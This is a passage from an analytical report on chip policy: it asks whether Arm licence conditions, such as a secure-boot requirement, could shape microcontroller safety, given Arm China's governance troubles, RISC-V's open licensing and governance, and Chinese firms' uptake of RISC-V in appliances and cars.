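Arm China's board voted in 2020 to dismiss its chief executive, Allen Wu, but he refused to leave, kept the company seal, which Chinese companies use to authorise documents, and remained in charge until 2022. Since April 2022, Wu and companies he controls have brought several lawsuits in China challenging Arm China's governance and its board's actions. Arm China has won every case that a trial court has decided, though some of those rulings can still be appealed. Arm warns that a defeat could change who runs Arm China and weaken SoftBank's oversight.

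Arm has also reported more mundane problems with Arm China. In its filing for the year to March 2025, Arm said that Arm China had paid late in the past and that getting accurate and timely information from it had been difficult. A year later, Arm added that it had also had trouble enforcing its right to audit Arm China. Arm believes it has solved the underlying problems but gives no assurance that they won't return.

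To apply the draft condition on secure boot to Arm China's customers, Arm would have to get the term into its agreement with Arm China, which would then have to put it into sublicences and enforce it. Testing those customers' chips would also require Arm China's cooperation, and Arm has had trouble getting even Arm China's accounts.

### Refusing a design and requiring a feature

Export controls got Arm to act quickly. It stopped work with Huawei on the day of the listing, and did not finish the review that allowed it to resume until months later. A law that threatened Arm's staff with personal liability would probably make Arm add a safety condition to new licences just as quickly, but this doesn't show how licensees would respond.

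Arm's refusal to license its designs mainly affects a firm's future products. This was serious for Huawei because phone makers need a faster processor almost every year, so it would soon have missed Arm's next designs. A maker of pump controllers can keep selling an older chip for years, so the threat of a cut-off is probably weaker for microcontrollers than for the products in these two cases.

Arm's memos stopped staff from sending Huawei any code or updates. If Arm did the same to a chip maker that had left out secure boot, the company would stop receiving Arm's fixes for security flaws while its existing chips stayed in use. The US government allowed for this problem in 2019 when it exempted security disclosures from the ban for 90 days. A regulator relying on Arm would need a similar exemption, and would have to make sure Arm knew it applied.

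To withhold a design, Arm only has to stop sending files and answering questions. It doesn't need to know anything about the customer's chip, whereas it would to enforce the draft condition. Once Arm cuts a company off, the two companies' engineers can no longer discuss how to fix the chip. The threat of withholding designs can therefore support a safety requirement, but carrying it out ends most of Arm's influence over that customer.

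If Arm's microcontroller cores have less than 25% controlled US content, the US government would also have to change its export control rules before it could attach conditions to their export from Britain. The British government would not have to work out how much of an Arm core was American.

### Did Chinese firms turn to alternatives?

There is little direct evidence that either episode drove a company away from Arm. In May 2019 Huawei told reporters that its "plan B" for software was its own operating system, which does not replace Arm's instruction set. TechNode wrote that the break had forced HiSilicon to look for alternatives, but did not name any. When Arm China announced that supply would continue, HiSilicon's chief information officer was among the speakers, which suggests that Huawei still wanted Arm's technology. Alibaba had a server chip based on Armv9 even without the V series.

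Arm warns investors that Chinese companies may increasingly develop their own technology or use that of its competitors. One reason it gives is concern about "actual, threatened or potential" action by the US, UK or Chinese governments. But this is only a warning about what could happen. Arm also cites Beijing's policy of self-sufficiency, which would push firms in the same direction even if nobody had ever cut off Huawei.

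The 2019 suspension probably made alternatives to Arm more attractive. Any Chinese chip maker could see that Arm had withdrawn support from a major customer in a day because of a decision in Washington that Arm could not reverse. For most microcontroller makers, switching would be a precaution, since neither the listing of Huawei nor the performance thresholds stopped them from buying Cortex-M cores. RISC-V is also free to use, so a company may adopt it simply to save money, and these two cases can't show whether companies switch for that reason or as a precaution.

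Arm's revenue does not suggest that Chinese firms are rapidly abandoning its designs. Its revenue from China rose by 7% in the year to March 2025 and by 17% in the year after, mainly because of royalties. China's share of Arm's revenue fell from 25% in the year to March 2023 to 18% in the year to March 2026 because sales elsewhere grew faster.

These figures are a poor guide to microcontrollers. Arm attributes the latest growth in its total royalties to products with higher rates per chip, such as those using Armv9. Royalties from one expensive phone processor can offset those lost on many cheap motor controllers. Royalties also arrive late, as Arm says a new design generally takes five years or more to reach finished products. A Chinese company that chose RISC-V for its next microcontroller because of what happened to Huawei could still be paying Arm royalties on the old one.

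## Why can nobody attach conditions to the use of RISC-V?

Nobody can attach conditions to the use of RISC-V because its creators published the instruction set without keeping any legal means of restricting what people build with it. A chip maker can use it without signing a contract, whereas using Arm's instruction set requires a contract with Arm, which can include conditions. A chip maker that uses RISC-V may still sign contracts for parts of the chip, including the core, and some of those suppliers could set conditions.

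### How RISC-V became free to use

Krste Asanović, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and his students Yunsup Lee and Andrew Waterman started RISC-V in May 2010. They needed an instruction set for their research and didn't want a proprietary one or any of the older open ones. Feng's *Amid U.S.–China chip rivalry, open-standard designers warn their vision is at risk* quotes Asanović as saying there was "no grand vision" and that RISC-V was "only for ourselves and our friends". Intel and Microsoft were paying for much of their laboratory's work on parallel computing, but neither had asked for an instruction set.

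The team published the first manual in May 2011. Three years later, Asanović and his colleague David Patterson argued in a paper that instruction sets should be free, like the standards behind Ethernet and the internet. According to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Annual Report 2025* (2026), an engineer at a small company read the paper and moved a camera project to RISC-V in three weeks, which led to the first commercial product.

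To control who uses an instruction set, an owner needs a legal right to enforce, usually a patent or a copyright. The Berkeley team filed no patents on RISC-V because it drew on ideas that were at least 40 years old. Copyright protects the text of the manual, but RISC-V International considers that the instructions themselves, and the binary codes that represent them, effectively entered the public domain when Berkeley published its reports.

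RISC-V International's *Preamble* states that the manual is under the Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 International licence, a standard public licence. Anyone may copy, share and adapt the text for any purpose, including commercial use, without paying. In return they must credit the authors, link to the licence and indicate any changes. They may not add terms that stop others from doing what the licence allows. The publisher can't revoke the licence for anyone who follows its terms. The licence does not cover patents or trademarks.

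Nothing in these terms concerns what a chip does. A designer who reads the manual and builds a motor controller without memory protection breaks no rule, and probably doesn't need the copyright licence unless they reproduce the text. A preface to an earlier edition, which Five EmbedDev has copied online, contains a promise that "this and future versions" would keep the same licence. If RISC-V International broke that promise, designers could keep using the editions already published.

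Patents are a little more complicated, because many companies have contributed to RISC-V since 2010 and could hold patents on what they added. RISC-V International's *Amended and Restated Internal Regulations* (2026) require a member that contributes to a specification to let implementers use, free of charge, any of its patents they can't avoid infringing. The licence covers only a "Compliant Implementation", and this limit is the nearest thing RISC-V has to a licence condition.

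To count as compliant, a processor must implement every mandatory part of at least one base specification. This is a test of compatibility, and a core with the 40 basic instructions and no safety circuitry can pass it. If the board of RISC-V International approved a new base that required some protective circuit, a designer who didn't want the circuit could implement an older base and still comply. The board could rewrite the definition of compliance, but under the regulations implementers would keep their existing rights after any amendment. Arm has the same problem with its perpetual licences, but with RISC-V every existing user has something like a perpetual licence.

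The regulations provide for non-member implementers but don't specify which licence gives a company that status. RISC-V International's *FAQ* promises "a permissive license for use by anyone", which suggests that a non-member needs nothing more. A cautious company can avoid the question by joining, which costs $5,000 a year if it has 500 employees or fewer.

### Optional extensions and private instructions

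RISC-V consists of a small mandatory base and optional extensions. The designer of a motor controller might take the 40 instructions of the basic 32-bit version, add eight for multiplication and division, and choose an extension that shortens common instructions so that programs take up less memory. They could keep the chip smaller by leaving out the extensions for floating-point arithmetic and for processing long lists of numbers.

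Designers can also add their own instructions. For example, a chip maker could add one for the trigonometry that motor control repeats thousands of times a second, without needing permission or having to publish it. The RISC-V specification reserves space for private instructions, so standard programs still run on the chip, but a program that uses the private instruction won't run on anyone else's. Arm allows something similar only on some newer Cortex-M cores.

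This flexibility makes it hard to require a safety feature through the instruction set. Hardware memory protection is itself optional in RISC-V, so a core without it is a normal RISC-V core. The flexibility also means programmers can't assume that two chips have the same extensions. RISC-V International is trying to fix this with profiles, each of which lists the extensions a chip must have to match it. It published a draft profile for microcontrollers and expected to approve a final version in 2026. A profile could include safety circuitry, but designers choose whether to follow one.

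### An instruction set, an open core and a commercial core

The RISC-V instruction set is free to everyone, but whoever designs a core that implements it may give the design away, sell it or keep it private. People often blur this difference by calling RISC-V "open source".

VexRiscv is a small core that anyone can download for free and use in a product. The only condition of its MIT licence is that copies keep the copyright notice. XiangShan is also free to download, but it is a much bigger core intended for high-performance computers, and a motor controller would have no use for one that size. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed it. *Sustaining Standards Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that they aimed to have a commercial version in 2025.

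Ibex, a 32-bit core maintained by the non-profit lowRISC, is the best evidence that companies will put a free core into a real product. It runs the firmware in OpenTitan, an open design for a security chip that manages keys and oversees secure boot. Manufacture of production-quality OpenTitan chips began in early 2025. The Taiwanese chip maker Nuvoton was preparing to ship them in volume, and Google planned to use them in Chromebooks. So a free core can be part of safety circuitry, but nobody who downloads Ibex has to use it that way. If its developers attached a safety condition to the next version, anyone could keep using the current one.

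SiFive, Andes, Codasip and Nuclei license RISC-V cores for money, much as Arm licenses the Cortex-M family. SiFive's founders include the three people who started RISC-V. They planned to design custom chips, but this was harder than they expected, so SiFive switched to licensing cores.

Customers pay for cores they could get free mainly because of verification, which means testing a core until a company is willing to build a product around it. RISC-V International says this is why companies began choosing ready-tested commercial cores between 2015 and 2019. A vendor can also take on legal risk. Codasip's *Open Source vs Commercial RISC-V Licensing Models* (2020) explains that a vendor offering indemnity will defend or settle a patent claim against its customer. Some vendors also sell certified cores. Design & Reuse published news in August 2026 that Andes's D23-SE core had met two levels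 of ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, including ASIL-D, the strictest. A car supplier that downloaded a free core would have to do much of the certification work itself.

### Where the parts of a RISC-V microcontroller come from

RISC-V International's specification covers only part of what a chip maker needs, and it warns designers that the rest may cost money. For a small microcontroller, the main parts and their suppliers are:

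| Part | Where a chip maker gets it | Who could attach a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | RISC-V International, free | Nobody |
| Core | A free project, a vendor such as Andes, or its own engineers | The vendor, if there is one |
| Compiler | GCC or LLVM, free | Nobody, in practice |
| Test suite | Free compatibility tests, plus its own or bought tests | Sellers of commercial tests |
| Peripherals | Its own designs or specialist vendors | The vendors |
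| Manufacture | Its own factory or a contract manufacturer | The factory, or its government |

The two main compilers, which translate a programmer's code into the chip's instructions, have supported RISC-V for years under open-source licences. A company like Renesas can reuse the peripherals from its other microcontrollers.

The free compatibility tests cover much less than full verification, which also has to catch faults that appear only in unusual combinations of events. The free parts therefore reduce a chip maker's costs less than the table might suggest. They still allow a company with enough good engineers to finish a design without signing a licence for its processor.

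Every chip is made in a factory, so a government could in theory require factories to refuse any design without safety circuitry. But microcontrollers don't need the most advanced manufacturing, and many factories in several countries, including China, can make them. A rule for factories would also cover Arm-based chips, so it would not depend on who licensed the core.

### Could core vendors impose the condition instead?

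Andes could put the draft condition on secure boot into its next licence, just as Arm could, but Andes's customers could leave more easily than Arm's.

Renesas uses Andes's N22 core in its RISC-V motor controller. If Andes demanded secure boot in the next model, Renesas could accept, buy a core from another vendor, take a free one such as Ibex, or design its own. CAST (2025), which sells small 32-bit RISC-V cores, lets customers start designing without paying a licence fee up front, so trying an alternative would cost Renesas little. The new core would run the same basic instructions, and Renesas could keep its own timers and converters.

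Switching would still take work. Engineers would have to connect the new core to the rest of the chip and verify the result. If the old core had private instructions, or handled urgent signals from the motor in its own way, programmers would have to rewrite the code that relied on those features. The lack of a settled microcontroller profile makes such differences more likely. But a company leaving Arm would have to do all this and also change instruction sets.

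Vendors of RISC-V cores advertise this freedom. Wasson (2026), in *For Automakers, RISC-V Isn't Just About Ownership*, advises car makers to choose an instruction set for its choice of suppliers, software reuse and long-term cost control. Wasson works for MIPS, which sells RISC-V cores, so this is a sales argument, but it would be an odd one to make if customers couldn't switch suppliers.

If every vendor imposed the same condition, buyers of commercial cores couldn't avoid it by switching vendors. No single government could easily arrange that, since SiFive is American, Andes is Taiwanese, Codasip is European and Nuclei is Chinese. The free cores would also remain available, so customers are likely to accept a vendor's condition only if they badly need what the vendor adds. A car supplier that depends on a certified core might well accept secure boot to keep it, but the maker of a toy drone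 doesn't need the certificate and could use a free core.

### RISC-V International and the move to Switzerland

Users of RISC-V still need somebody to maintain the specification and approve extensions. The RISC-V Foundation, legally based in the US state of Delaware, took on this job in 2015 with 36 founding members. In March 2020 it became RISC-V International, a Swiss association.

RISC-V International says it moved to Switzerland to calm fears of political disruption, because companies around the world wanted assurance, before investing in RISC-V, that they would keep their access to it. It denies that the move was a response to any one country, company, government or event, and points out that there were no US export restrictions on RISC-V. Asanović was more direct when he spoke to Feng, saying that India, Europe and Japan, as well as China, were "very worried about U.S. controlling the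 technology".

CSIS gives a narrower reason for the move, that the organisation wanted to avoid possible breaches of US sanctions on Huawei and other Chinese members. But RISC-V International first raised the idea at a meeting in December 2018, five months before the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, so the listing may have sped up the move but can't have been its original cause.

The move affected who has legal authority over the organisation that approves future versions of the instruction set. American companies and engineers who take part are still subject to US law, which is why some members of Congress have looked at restricting their participation. The move didn't make the instruction set any freer, because a Chinese engineer could already download the manual while the foundation was in Delaware.

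### Who sits on the board

CSIS put the membership at more than 4,600 in 2025, up from 236 in 2019, across 70 countries. Most of the influence belongs to members that pay for it, under rules last amended in May 2026:

| Type of member | Annual fee | Representation on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Premier, with a board seat | At least $250,000 | One director each |
| Premier, standard | $100,000 | Elects three directors jointly with strategic members |
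| Strategic | $5,000 to $35,000, depending on size | Elects the same three |
| Community | Free | Elects two directors, one of them an academic |

Both kinds of Premier member can also appoint someone to the Technical Steering Committee, which must adopt a new specification before the board can ratify it. Huawei, Alibaba, Google and Qualcomm were all on the committee when CSIS described it.

Of the 24 premier members that CSIS counted in 2025, 12 were Chinese and 9 were American, with one each from Taiwan, Brazil and Spain. Chinese companies did not necessarily hold half the board, because some premier members pay the lower fee, which doesn't buy a seat, and other kinds of member elect five of the directors. CSIS does not count the Chinese directors, but it describes both the board and the wider membership as divided among the United States, China and Europe, with the United States slightly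 ahead. Moore (2026), in April slides for RISC-V International, splits the membership into rough thirds for Asia, the Americas and Europe.

At least 80% of the directors must vote for any change to the regulations, including the patent rules. If the board is divided roughly as evenly as CSIS suggests, either the Chinese or the American directors could block a change on their own. Adding a safety condition to those rules would therefore need support from both groups, and even then it would not affect existing rights.

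### The right to call a chip RISC-V

Anyone may use, modify and sell a processor based on the RISC-V specification, and RISC-V International's rules apply only to those who want to use the name, as Turley (2021) explains in *RISC-V Fast Tracks Simpler Extensions*. RISC-V International controls the name, which is a registered trademark. Its *Brand Guidelines* let only member organisations use the name on commercial products, while researchers may use it freely for non-commercial work. A design that uses the name must also comply with the specification, so a chip maker may add private instructions in the reserved space but can't change the standard ones.

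RISC-V International does not yet run a full certification scheme. In September 2025 its rules still let a company call a core "RISC-V Compatible" with a basic profile if it followed the branding policy, which relied on published tests. By August 2026 RISC-V International had retired that programme and was promising a certification programme in its place. It intends the first processor certificates for internal use. The requirements it has written for them cover only the instructions that ordinary programs use and leave out the privileged part of the specification, which includes memory protection, so a chip could meet them all without having any safety circuitry.

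A chip sold without the RISC-V name runs exactly the same programs. Its maker can't use the logo or put the name on the data sheet, and loses some of the confidence of customers who want to know that standard tools will work. This matters most for a general-purpose microcontroller that outside programmers will use. It hardly matters for a chip like Renesas's motor controller, which comes with its software already loaded, so the appliance maker may never need to know which instruction set it uses.

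Going without the name can have more serious consequences if the maker has changed the standard instructions. The core would probably no longer be a compliant implementation, so the maker could lose the free licence to members' patents, and ordinary compilers might produce code that fails on the core. But a maker that leaves out secure boot has no reason to change the instructions. If RISC-V International reserved the name for chips with secure boot, that maker could remove the logo and keep selling the same chip.

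## How far have Chinese chip designers moved to RISC-V?

Chinese companies already sell RISC-V microcontrollers in volume for smart-home devices and, since late 2025, for car headlights. Espressif, one of the best known, now designs its new chips around RISC-V. Most of the others still sell Arm-based chips too. The size of the shift is hard to measure because the published figures cover different things and few include microcontrollers.

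### What the shipment figures count

The most quoted figure is 10 billion. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Sees Significant Growth and Technical Progress in 2022* (2022), a December press release, gives it as the number of RISC-V cores "in the market", so it is a running total. Design & Reuse later carried an article claiming that the world produced 10 billion RISC-V chips in 2022 alone, half of them in China. That is hard to believe, because Mitchell (2022), in *Over 10 billion RISC-V cores are in use, but where are they?*, puts worldwide sales of all microcontrollers at 25.6 billion a year. The claim about China's share seems to have started as a forecast. DIGITIMES Asia reports that the technology chief of ESWIN, a Beijing chip company, expected China's share of RISC-V core shipments to reach about 50% before 2027.

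Core counts are much higher than chip counts because one large chip can contain many cores. Nvidia shipped a billion RISC-V cores in 2024, according to RISC-V International's annual report, but these do jobs such as power management inside its graphics processors, and Nvidia doesn't sell them separately. Jon Peddie Research, a market analyst, finds that RISC-V has matured first in embedded controllers and in such "housekeeping" cores.

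RISC-V International's *More Than 16 Billion RISC-V Chips Forecasted by 2030* (2023) gives a total of just over 1 billion chips by November 2023. Combined with the earlier figure of 10 billion cores, that implies nearly ten cores per chip, but a simple microcontroller has one or two. Either large chips accounted for most of the cores or one of the figures is wrong. Mitchell noticed in 2022 that distributors stocked hardly any RISC-V devices, and suspected that many of the cores were in products that never go on open sale or were "soft cores", which engineers load onto reprogrammable chips.

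CSIS wrote in 2025 that there were over 2 billion RISC-V chips and that the number would grow to 20 billion by 2031. The 20 billion figure resembles a forecast of shipments by the SHD Group, a Californian consultancy, so the 2 billion may also be one year's shipments rather than all RISC-V chips in existence. SHD's latest estimate for 2025 is about 6.9 billion chips, according to *中国RISC-V，百花齐放*, a June 2026 article on the Chinese technology news site TMTPost.

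RISC-V International's *Behind The Scenes of SHD Group's 2026 RISC-V Market Forecast* (2026) explains how SHD makes its forecast. SHD lists almost 60 kinds of product, estimates which chips go into each, and then works out what share of those chips contain a RISC-V core. It also held more than 70 interviews with vendors. This method counts a chip as RISC-V even if RISC-V plays only a minor part in it. For example, it would count the RV1126, a camera chip from the Chinese company Rockchip that has four Arm cores and one small RISC-V controller.

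| Figure | What it counts | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 billion, 2022 | Cores, running total | RISC-V International |
| Just over 1 billion, 2023 | Chips, running total | RISC-V International |
| Over 2 billion, 2025 | Chips, possibly one year's shipments | CSIS |
| About 6.9 billion, 2025 | Chips with any RISC-V core, one year's shipments | SHD Group |

SHD Group (2024) forecast shipments of 16.2 billion chips by 2030. By July 2025 it was forecasting more than 20 billion by 2031, and by June 2026 it had raised the 2031 figure to 35.9 billion. SHD's analyst attributes the latest increase to better data from Chinese companies. This suggests that earlier editions undercounted China, and it shows that the forecasts depend heavily on what Chinese companies choose to tell SHD.

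Claims about RISC-V's market share need similar care. In October 2025 RISC-V International relayed news that RISC-V had reached 25% of the market. Williams warns in *Meta and Qualcomm push RISC-V market share towards 25%* that this may cover only the markets where RISC-V is already established. SHD's other numbers support that warning. GMT8 Press' *By 2031, the shipment volume of RISC-V will exceed 20 billion units* (2025) reports that SHD put the share at 5.9% in 2024 and expected 25.7% only in 2031. RISC-V International's annual report has since raised the forecast for 2031 to 33.7%. All these percentages are of a market that includes phone processors and AI accelerators.

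The most direct estimate for microcontrollers is older and much lower. According to Electronics B2B's *By 2030, RISC-V will reach 53.4% AI accelerators*, SHD estimated that 2.5% of microcontrollers had RISC-V cores in 2022, and predicted 3.5% for 2023 and 19.9% by 2030. Based on Mitchell's figure for total sales, 2.5% would be about 640 million chips a year. SHD made this forecast before it got the better Chinese data, so 19.9% may well be too low. But the forecast is a better guide to the microcontrollers that run motors and valves than any of the estimates in the billions above, because it excludes controllers built into larger chips.

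China's share of RISC-V shipments is probably around half, though the sources don't agree on what makes a chip Chinese. GMT8 Press' *Accelerate Transformation to Drive Scale Applications of RISC-V Chips* quotes Shi Huikang, an official at China's industry ministry, saying that China contributed more than half of shipments in 2024. *RISC-V Pivots from Academia to Industrial Heavyweight* (Valerio, 2026) gives 50%. TMTPost puts China's annual shipments at over 3 billion chips and calls this half the world total, although 3 billion is only about 43% of SHD's world total of 6.9 billion. TMTPost also calls China the largest market for using RISC-V chips, but chips used in China may be designed elsewhere.

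Even a single company's shipment total may include many cores that are not RISC-V. Alibaba licenses a family of cores called XuanTie, and Design & Reuse reports that more than 4 billion had shipped by early 2024. But SemiWiki reported in an earlier article that XuanTie shipments had passed 200 million by the end of 2020, and that most processors in the family used other instruction sets.

### Microcontroller makers

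Espressif, a Shanghai company that makes Wi-Fi and Bluetooth microcontrollers for smart-home products, has moved furthest to RISC-V. It launched its first RISC-V chip, the ESP32-C3, in 2020. TMTPost reports that all its new products since then have used RISC-V cores of its own design and that they have become one of its main sources of revenue. The range now extends from chips for very low-power sensors to the ESP32-P4, which is for smart-home control screens. The ESP32-C6 was the first RISC-V chip to pass Level 2 of the PSA security certification scheme, so using an open instruction set has not stopped Espressif from building in protection. Espressif's earlier ESP32 chips used Xtensa cores, which the US company Cadence licenses, so its move to RISC-V was not a move away from Arm.

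WCH, based in Nanjing, competes at the cheapest end of the microcontroller market. Its CH32V003 is a 48-megahertz RISC-V microcontroller with 2 kilobytes of working memory, and sells in bulk for around 10 US cents. That price leaves almost no room for the cost of extra circuitry. WCH also sells microcontrollers with Arm's Cortex-M cores.

GigaDevice, in Beijing, has sold RISC-V microcontrollers called GD32V since 2019. Mitchell names the GD32V and the ESP32-C3 as the two famous RISC-V examples on the Chinese market, but GigaDevice is better known for chips compatible with the STM32, an Arm-based microcontroller from the European company STMicroelectronics. A customer can replace an STM32 with one of those compatible chips and keep most of the existing software, which is harder to do with a RISC-V chip.

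Other Chinese companies use RISC-V in larger processors. Allwinner's D1, with a XuanTie core, is in mass production for robot vacuum cleaners, smart speakers and home appliances. Allwinner's newer V821 has two RISC-V cores and goes into cameras, door locks and AI glasses. These products show that Chinese appliance makers will buy RISC-V chips, though a processor for a smart speaker does a different job from a motor controller. None of these companies' RISC-V volumes is well documented, so they can't be added up to check SHD's estimate.

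### RISC-V in Chinese cars

The clearest case of a Chinese manufacturer adopting RISC-V for control equipment is the M100, a microcontroller for headlights, ambient lighting and switches. It comes from Cercis Semiconductor, also known as Zijing, which the carmaker Great Wall Motor set up through its technical centre. TechInsights' *Will Automotive RISC-V End ARM's Dominance?* dates the announcement to September 2024, and production began on 18 December 2025. Gasgoo, a news site covering the Chinese car industry, reports in *RISC-V, After Entering Vehicles, What Does It Compete On?* (2026) that a car can contain up to 17 of these chips and that Great Wall plans to fit them to 2.5 million vehicles within five years. Cercis calls the M100 the world's first RISC-V automotive chip in mass production, but industry insiders told Gasgoo that several Chinese RISC-V microcontrollers for cars had entered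 mass production since August 2024.

In October 2026 Cercis announced that it had shipped more than 10 million automotive-grade chips. That total may include chips that don't use RISC-V, because Cercis also makes power and driver chips, and Gasgoo's *Cercis Semiconductor Auto-Grade Chip Shipments Top 10 Million, RISC-V Clears Another Hurdle* (2026) gives no breakdown.

Great Wall's plan allows a rough check of the 10 million figure. If all 2.5 million vehicles had the full 17 chips, Great Wall would need 42.5 million over five years, or 8.5 million a year. The M100 had been in production for less than ten months when Cercis made its announcement, and at that rate Great Wall would have needed about 7 million. The 10 million seems likely to include chips other than the M100, although Cercis has more than 15 customers and could have sold the rest elsewhere.

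Headlights and switches are an easy place to start with RISC-V. Each function is fairly independent, a fault doesn't make the driver lose control of the car, and the new chip can sometimes fit the old one's socket. Braking and steering are harder because a new core needs safety certification. Li Weili, a processor architect at Alibaba, told a conference in September 2026 that this takes three to five years (Gasgoo, *Automotive RISC-V Functional Safety R&D Takes 3–5 Years*, 2026). For the strictest safety level, designers usually run two identical cores side by side and compare their results, which doubles the area and the power. For a lower level, they can rely on test software instead, but it has to detect 90% of faults without delaying the chip's normal work and fit in very little memory.

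Several carmakers described their plans in November 2026, when the German chip maker Infineon launched its first RISC-V microcontroller platform for cars, the AURIX RC1, at an event in China. Gasgoo's *RISC-V enters vehicles, automakers begin drawing up timelines* (2026) reports that customers can already develop software on a simulated version and that Infineon plans samples for 2027. The blogger 大学生小青年 (2026), in *RISC-V上车，车企开始排时间表*, gives a fuller account of what the carmakers said. Together with the two carmakers that already have chips of their own, their positions are:

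| Carmaker | RISC-V chip | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Great Wall | M100, for lights and switches | In production since December 2025 |
| Dongfeng | DF30, for engine control | Production planned for 2026 |
| Chery | Infineon's RC1 | Among the first users; samples in 2027 |
| Leapmotor | Not named | "Very soon", in new models |
| Geely | Not named | Wants trials in simple functions first |

Few of these are firm dates. Chery's plan with Infineon has milestones in 2027, 2029 and 2030, but these are for joint white papers on technical interfaces. Leapmotor said that most of its current microcontrollers use Arm or other proprietary designs. Geely's head of intelligent hardware asked how much existing software would run on the new chips, who would provide evidence of their safety, and who would maintain them over a car's long life. An executive at the parts maker Luxshare described a circular problem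 in which carmakers wait for better tools before choosing a chip, but better tools depend on more software, which depends on more cars.

United Automotive Electronic Systems, which supplies carmakers with more than 40 million controllers and smart components a year, has tested RISC-V cores. It found that they still score lower than Arm's Cortex-M7 on benchmarks, but that speed is no longer the main obstacle. The larger differences are in memory, internal connections, the handling of urgent signals and compilers. The company has got one controller working with cores from two RISC-V vendors and with three operating systems.

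### State support

China's government has backed RISC-V for years. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, was a founding member of the RISC-V Foundation in 2015. Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, credits researchers returning from Berkeley with starting the academy's RISC-V work. CSIS reports that the government offers incentives for RISC-V design, mainly to companies in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen and more recently in Wuhan. CSIS does not give the value of these incentives, so it is hard to judge how many companies would have chosen RISC-V without them.

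CSIS also noted March 2025 reports that Beijing planned national guidance to encourage the use of RISC-V chips. It is unclear whether the government ever issued that guidance as a separate document. Shi promoted large-scale use of RISC-V at a summit in Shanghai that July. In November 2026 Zhang Yongwei, who heads the China EV100 research institute, said the new five-year plans for the electronics and car industries include RISC-V as a technical route. That gives officials a reason to fund RISC-V projects, but Zhang did not mention any requirement that chip makers use it.

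Industry bodies do much of the practical work of moving Chinese chip designers to RISC-V. An alliance of local RISC-V start-ups had grown to 173 companies by mid-2023. That year, nine chip designers, including Alibaba's chip unit and the start-up StarFive, formed a patent alliance to share their intellectual property and license it to others. This lowers the risk that Chinese designers will sue one another. If the patent alliance came to hold patents that other chip makers needed, it could also set conditions for using them, though those makers could still implement the instruction set freely.

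Work began in 2026 on automotive industry standards covering RISC-V. The industry ministry, the market regulator and the body that oversees state-owned companies support a separate alliance for testing and certifying automotive chips. Infineon has joined the alliance, so Chinese support for RISC-V doesn't necessarily shut out foreign suppliers.

### Cost, customisation and control

Zhang (2023), writing in a Chinese electronics newspaper, says RISC-V's central advantage is that it is completely free and open, with no risk of copyright disputes. Chinese companies still pay for ready-made RISC-V cores, but less than for Arm cores. Industry insiders told Gasgoo that a licence for an Arm core costs from several million yuan to more than 10 million, and that a commercial RISC-V core costs about a tenth as much. The Gasgoo article also cites data showing Arm's fees to be several times higher than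 the insiders said, with royalties mostly between 1% and 2% of the chip's price.

How much a company saves per chip by choosing RISC-V over Arm depends on how many chips it sells. Suppose a company pays 10 million yuan, roughly $1.5 million, for an Arm core and sells 100 million chips at 10 cents each. The licence adds about 1.5 cents per chip, and a 2% royalty adds another 0.2 cents. If a RISC-V core cost a tenth as much to license, the fee would add only 0.15 cents per chip. A company that sold a million chips at $5 each would spend $1.50 per chip on the Arm licence, so the up-front fee matters far more than the royalty for low-volume products. Arm's Flexible Access narrows the gap in up-front fees between Arm and RISC-V for companies that qualify.

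Xu Xingkui, Cercis's chief strategy officer, compares using Arm to renting a home, where the tenant can only "decorate the interior", and using RISC-V to building one. Cercis says that the M100's customisable features shortened development by about 40%. Chery, by contrast, wants standard chips from different suppliers, so that it can adapt its software once and then change chips as easily as it changes a setting. Both companies like RISC-V's openness, but if companies like Cercis add too many private instructions, their chips would be harder for Chery to swap.

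Chinese writers often call security of supply *zizhu kekong*, or "independent and controllable". TMTPost's *一步一个脚印，RISC-V落地生根*, an analysis from August 2026, lists it with cost, power consumption and customisation among the reasons to choose RISC-V, and argues that carmakers can use the architecture to reduce the risk of losing a supplier. Arm's suspension of Huawei in 2019 is the obvious precedent. Xia Xianzhao, an expert at the car industry's main standards and testing body, thinks Chinese carmakers invest in RISC-V first to secure their survival and only then for flexibility. Chery has a more ordinary purchasing concern. It wants at least two or three suppliers for every key part, so that it doesn't replace one dependence with another.

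A cheaper Arm licence would therefore win back only some of these customers. Those trying to save money might accept one even with a safety condition, but companies that want control over their own supply would see the condition as another reason to avoid Arm.

### Companies that disappear and companies that keep Arm

Wu Wei, who heads a RISC-V group in Beijing, told Feng in 2026 that many of the Chinese companies involved are immature and disappear when their investment runs out. Counts of alliance members and new designs therefore overstate the move to RISC-V, since a start-up can join an alliance and announce a chip without ever shipping many. The turnover is also a problem for makers of long-lived equipment. A pump maker, for example, may need the same controller for 15 years, which a start-up with two years of funding can't credibly promise.

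Established companies tend to add RISC-V to what they already sell. Ye Qi, a senior manager at the carmaker SAIC, told Gasgoo that car companies would often rather buy expensive foreign chips than risk switching, and that NXP, Infineon and Renesas hold about 70% of the market for high-end microcontrollers. Xu expects RISC-V and Arm to coexist for a long time. So does TMTPost, which predicted "selective replacement" in an August analysis, with RISC-V growing fastest in products where cost, power or control over supply matters most. Its examples include industrial control and connected devices, which use many microcontrollers.

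Some companies combine the two instruction sets on one chip. Allwinner's MR153, a processor for controlling robots, uses four Arm cores for general computing and a RISC-V core for tasks that need an immediate response, such as moving a joint. Customers have begun trial production with it. Allwinner still needs an Arm licence for the chip, so the draft condition would cover both it and the RP2350.

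## How much influence over microcontrollers would an Arm licence condition still have?

An Arm licence condition requiring secure boot would probably cover about a fifth of new microcontrollers at best, and fewer in its first five years. Most microcontrollers use Arm's cores, but many chip makers hold contracts that Arm can't reopen. Some of the other chip makers would switch to a non-Arm core to avoid paying for the extra circuit.

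### Arm's share of the market

Arm doesn't give its market share for microcontrollers alone. The closest figure is in the prospectus for its 2023 stock market listing, where Arm estimated its share of "IoT and embedded" chips at 64.5% in 2022, up from 58.4% in 2020. This category includes the chips in washing machines, thermostats, drones and motor controllers, but also those in digital and surveillance cameras, which are often much more powerful than a microcontroller. Arm valued the whole category at $41.5 billion. The heise online article *Europe's microcontroller market leaders* reports that the research firm Omdia put the world's microcontroller sales in 2025 at about $22.1 billion, so roughly half of Arm's category must consist of other chips.

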